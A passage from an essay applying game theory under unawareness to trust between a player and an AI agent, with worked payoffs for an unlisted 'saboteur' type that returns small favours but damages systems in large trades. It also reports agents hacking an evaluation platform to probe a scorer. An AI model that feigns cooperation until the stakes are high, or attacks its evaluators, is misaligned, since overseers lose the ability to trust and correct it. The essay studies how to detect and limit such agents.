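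Suppose instead that the agent would normally return the favour, which gives each of them 2, but it can also make an unlisted move: copying A's private data, which gives the agent 3 and A −1. An unaware A expects 2 from sharing, shares, and loses 1. If the agent told A about the move, A would withhold and the agent would get only 1. A better-informed player therefore gains from revealing a move when it would do better against the other player's best response to the full game than against their best response to the smaller one.

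In the dispute over strength, an opponent's silence revealed that it was weak, but here silence doesn't expose the agent, because A doesn't know there is anything to disclose. Halpern and Rêgo mention dishonest companies that rely on customers not knowing they can complain, and a model by Filiz in which an insurer decides which risks to mention in a contract. Using a hidden move can reveal it, so an agent that can surprise A only once has a reason to wait until the stakes are high.

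Halpern and Rêgo's solution, generalised Nash equilibrium, gives each player a strategy for each game it might believe it is playing. Each strategy must be a best response within that game. In effect, A before it hears of the joint method and A afterwards are different players, because the first can't plan for a discovery it doesn't expect. To prove that every game of this kind has such an equilibrium, Halpern and Rêgo join all the players' versions of the game into one ordinary game, in which a chance move picks the version.

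But some of these equilibria are unconvincing. Even if both players know about the joint method, A may withhold because it expects the agent to work alone, and since A never shares, this plan doesn't lower the agent's payoff. Rêgo and Halpern (2007), in *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, extend a stricter solution, sequential equilibrium, to games with unaware players. Sequential equilibrium requires the agent to choose the best action wherever it might have to move, so the agent would use the joint method if A shared. Rêgo and Halpern also reject a defence of the original plan in which the agent leaves a program to carry it out and can't interfere. They argue that a player that discovers new moves has to write a new program, so it can't commit itself in this way.

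### An unlisted type in the sharing game

Suppose A's list contains only two types, reciprocators with probability 95% and exploiters with probability 5%. At the original payoffs, sharing has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.75.

Now move five percentage points from reciprocators to an unlisted saboteur. It returns every favour in small trades, but in a large one it damages A's systems and costs A 60. Sharing in a large trade is then worth

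0.90 × 3 − 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 60 = −0.4

A should withhold once the saboteur's probability is above about 4.4%. But A doesn't know that this type exists, so it shares.

Small trades can't correct the mistake, and they make A more confident. If exploiters keep even small favours, one returned favour rules them out, and A then expects to gain 3 from a large trade. If A had included the saboteur, the probability of a reciprocator would be 18/19 and A would expect to lose 0.32 from a large trade.

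As with the patient exploiter, A would learn nothing from further small trades and statistical tests, so before anything goes wrong it has to prepare for types that may be missing from its list.

### A type called "other"

A could add a single type to cover everything it hasn't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo do this for moves. A player that suspects its opponent has unknown options adds a "virtual move" to its view of the game and estimates the payoffs that would follow. They compare this to a chess program, which searches a limited number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the position. A's estimates are harder to make, because a chess program can draw on many earlier games, while A has no record of the consequences of moves it can't describe.

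To use a type called "other", A needs to decide how likely that type is to return a small favour and how much A would lose to it in a large trade. Suppose A starts with probabilities of 90% for reciprocators, 5% for exploiters and 5% for "other", and then sees ten small favours returned. The table shows what A would then expect from a large trade.

| Chance that "other" returns a small favour | If "other" costs 2 | If "other" costs 60 |
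|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100% | 2.74 | −0.32 |

If A assumes that "other" behaves unpredictably, ten returned favours reduce its probability to nearly zero, and the loss it could cause hardly matters. If A assumes that "other" is as likely as a reciprocator to behave well, its probability stays at about 5%, and A's decision depends entirely on A's guess about that loss. The first assumption protects A against agents that behave strangely before they do harm, but only the second protects it against the saboteur. The second also stops A from ever learning to trust a reciprocator from small trades.

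A might instead admit that it can't choose one probability. Karni and Vierø describe a model by Kochov in which a decision maker who knows its view is incomplete has a set of priors. If A thinks the saboteur-like part of "other" could take between 0 and 10 percentage points of probability from the reciprocators, and that sharing with it loses 60, then sharing in a large trade has an expected payoff between −3.55 and 2.75. This range describes A's uncertainty more accurately, but A still needs a rule for choosing when the range includes both gains and losses.

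Knowing that something may be missing can still be useful. Halpern and Rêgo point out that a player may delay a decision because it expects to learn about more moves, or seek peace because it suspects that its enemy has an unknown weapon. For instance, A could delay a large trade while other people test the agent, but this would help only if their tests were likely to reveal behaviour that A's small trades could not.

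### A larger list built from actions and consequences

A can also make its list longer. Karni and Vierø define a state as an assignment of one consequence to every available action, so a modeller can generate all the states automatically. With two actions (a small trade and a large one) and two consequences (the agent returns the favour or keeps the resource), there are four states. In one of them, the agent returns the favour in small trades and keeps the resource in large ones, so the list includes a patient exploiter even if nobody has thought of one.

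The method doesn't reveal the saboteur until someone adds "damages A's systems" to the consequences, which raises the number of states to nine. It can therefore reveal overlooked links between known actions and known consequences, but not new actions or consequences. Karni and Vierø's example is Columbus, who could have planned for losing ships, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. The list of states also grows quickly, reaching 59,049 with ten actions and three consequences.

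A list of possible goals can also be incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than stealing answer keys. A list with answer theft as the only motive would have missed this one.

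### Updating after a discovery

If A learns about saboteurs, perhaps from somebody else's loss, it has to revise its probabilities to include them. Bayes' rule can't do this for a type that wasn't on A's list. Karni and Vierø propose a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When new possibilities appear, the probabilities of the old ones all shrink by the same proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. They derive this from assumptions about choice, mainly that a discovery doesn't change how a person ranks options that differ only in the old states.

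The effect depends on what A has discovered. If damage is a new consequence, A adds saboteurs to the old list of types. Reciprocators and exploiters started at 19 to 1 and keep that ratio, so if saboteurs get a probability of 5%, the other two fall to 90.25% and 4.75%. A large trade is then worth −0.39.

If large trades are a new action, the discovery divides an old state into several new ones. A had used "reciprocator" for any agent that returned favours in small trades. That group keeps its 95%, but A now divides it into 90% true reciprocators and 5% saboteurs, as in the original calculation. Adding saboteurs as a separate type gives almost the same result here, but the two methods would differ more if exploiters were common. If reciprocators and exploiters started at 60% and 40%, adding a separate 5% for saboteurs would leave them at 57% and 38%, while dividing the first group would leave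 them at 55% and 40%.

The rule doesn't specify how much probability the new type should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify where the first prior should come from either, and that in both cases the probabilities can be inferred from a person's choices. That is a fair defence of the rule as a description of how people choose, but it doesn't help A decide, because sharing is worth 2.12 if one percentage point of probability moves from reciprocators to saboteurs and −0.4 if five do. Halpern and Rêgo also point out that a player who learns of a new chance event may not know how likely it is.

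A discovery can also change the odds among the types A already knew about if it brings other evidence. Suppose A hears about saboteurs from a developer who admits that its training often produces agents that hide their goals. A then has reason to raise the probability of ordinary exploiters as well. Reverse Bayesianism covers the addition of the new type, but A still needs Bayes' rule to update on the other evidence. Neither rule would have protected A from a saboteur's first attack if that attack was how A learned that saboteurs exist.

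### Limiting the loss

A can protect itself without knowing which type its model is missing if it can limit the harm any agent could do. Suppose A removes the agent's access to most of its systems, so that A would lose at most 20 from sabotage instead of 60. Even if the probability of a saboteur is 5%, a large trade would have an expected payoff of 0.90 × 3 − 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 1.6. At that probability, the expected payoff stays positive for any maximum loss below 52.

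A could also divide the large trade into ten equal parts and stop after the first loss. If gains and losses divide in the same way, A still gains a total of 3 from a reciprocator, and loses at most 0.2 to an exploiter and at most 6 to a saboteur. The trade is then worth at least 2.39. A saboteur that waits for a larger prize may behave well throughout. A then gains from the trade but still doesn't know the agent's type.

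Some losses can't be divided, however. If A has to give the agent a password before the first part, the agent could do all the damage at once. The limits must also work whatever the agent does, because a rule that only a cooperative agent would follow doesn't protect against a saboteur.

A can set such a limit without listing motives or assigning probabilities, but A must know what the agent could affect. If A disconnects its own systems and the agent uses the computing time to attack somebody else, A may be liable for damage that its limit of 20 did not include.
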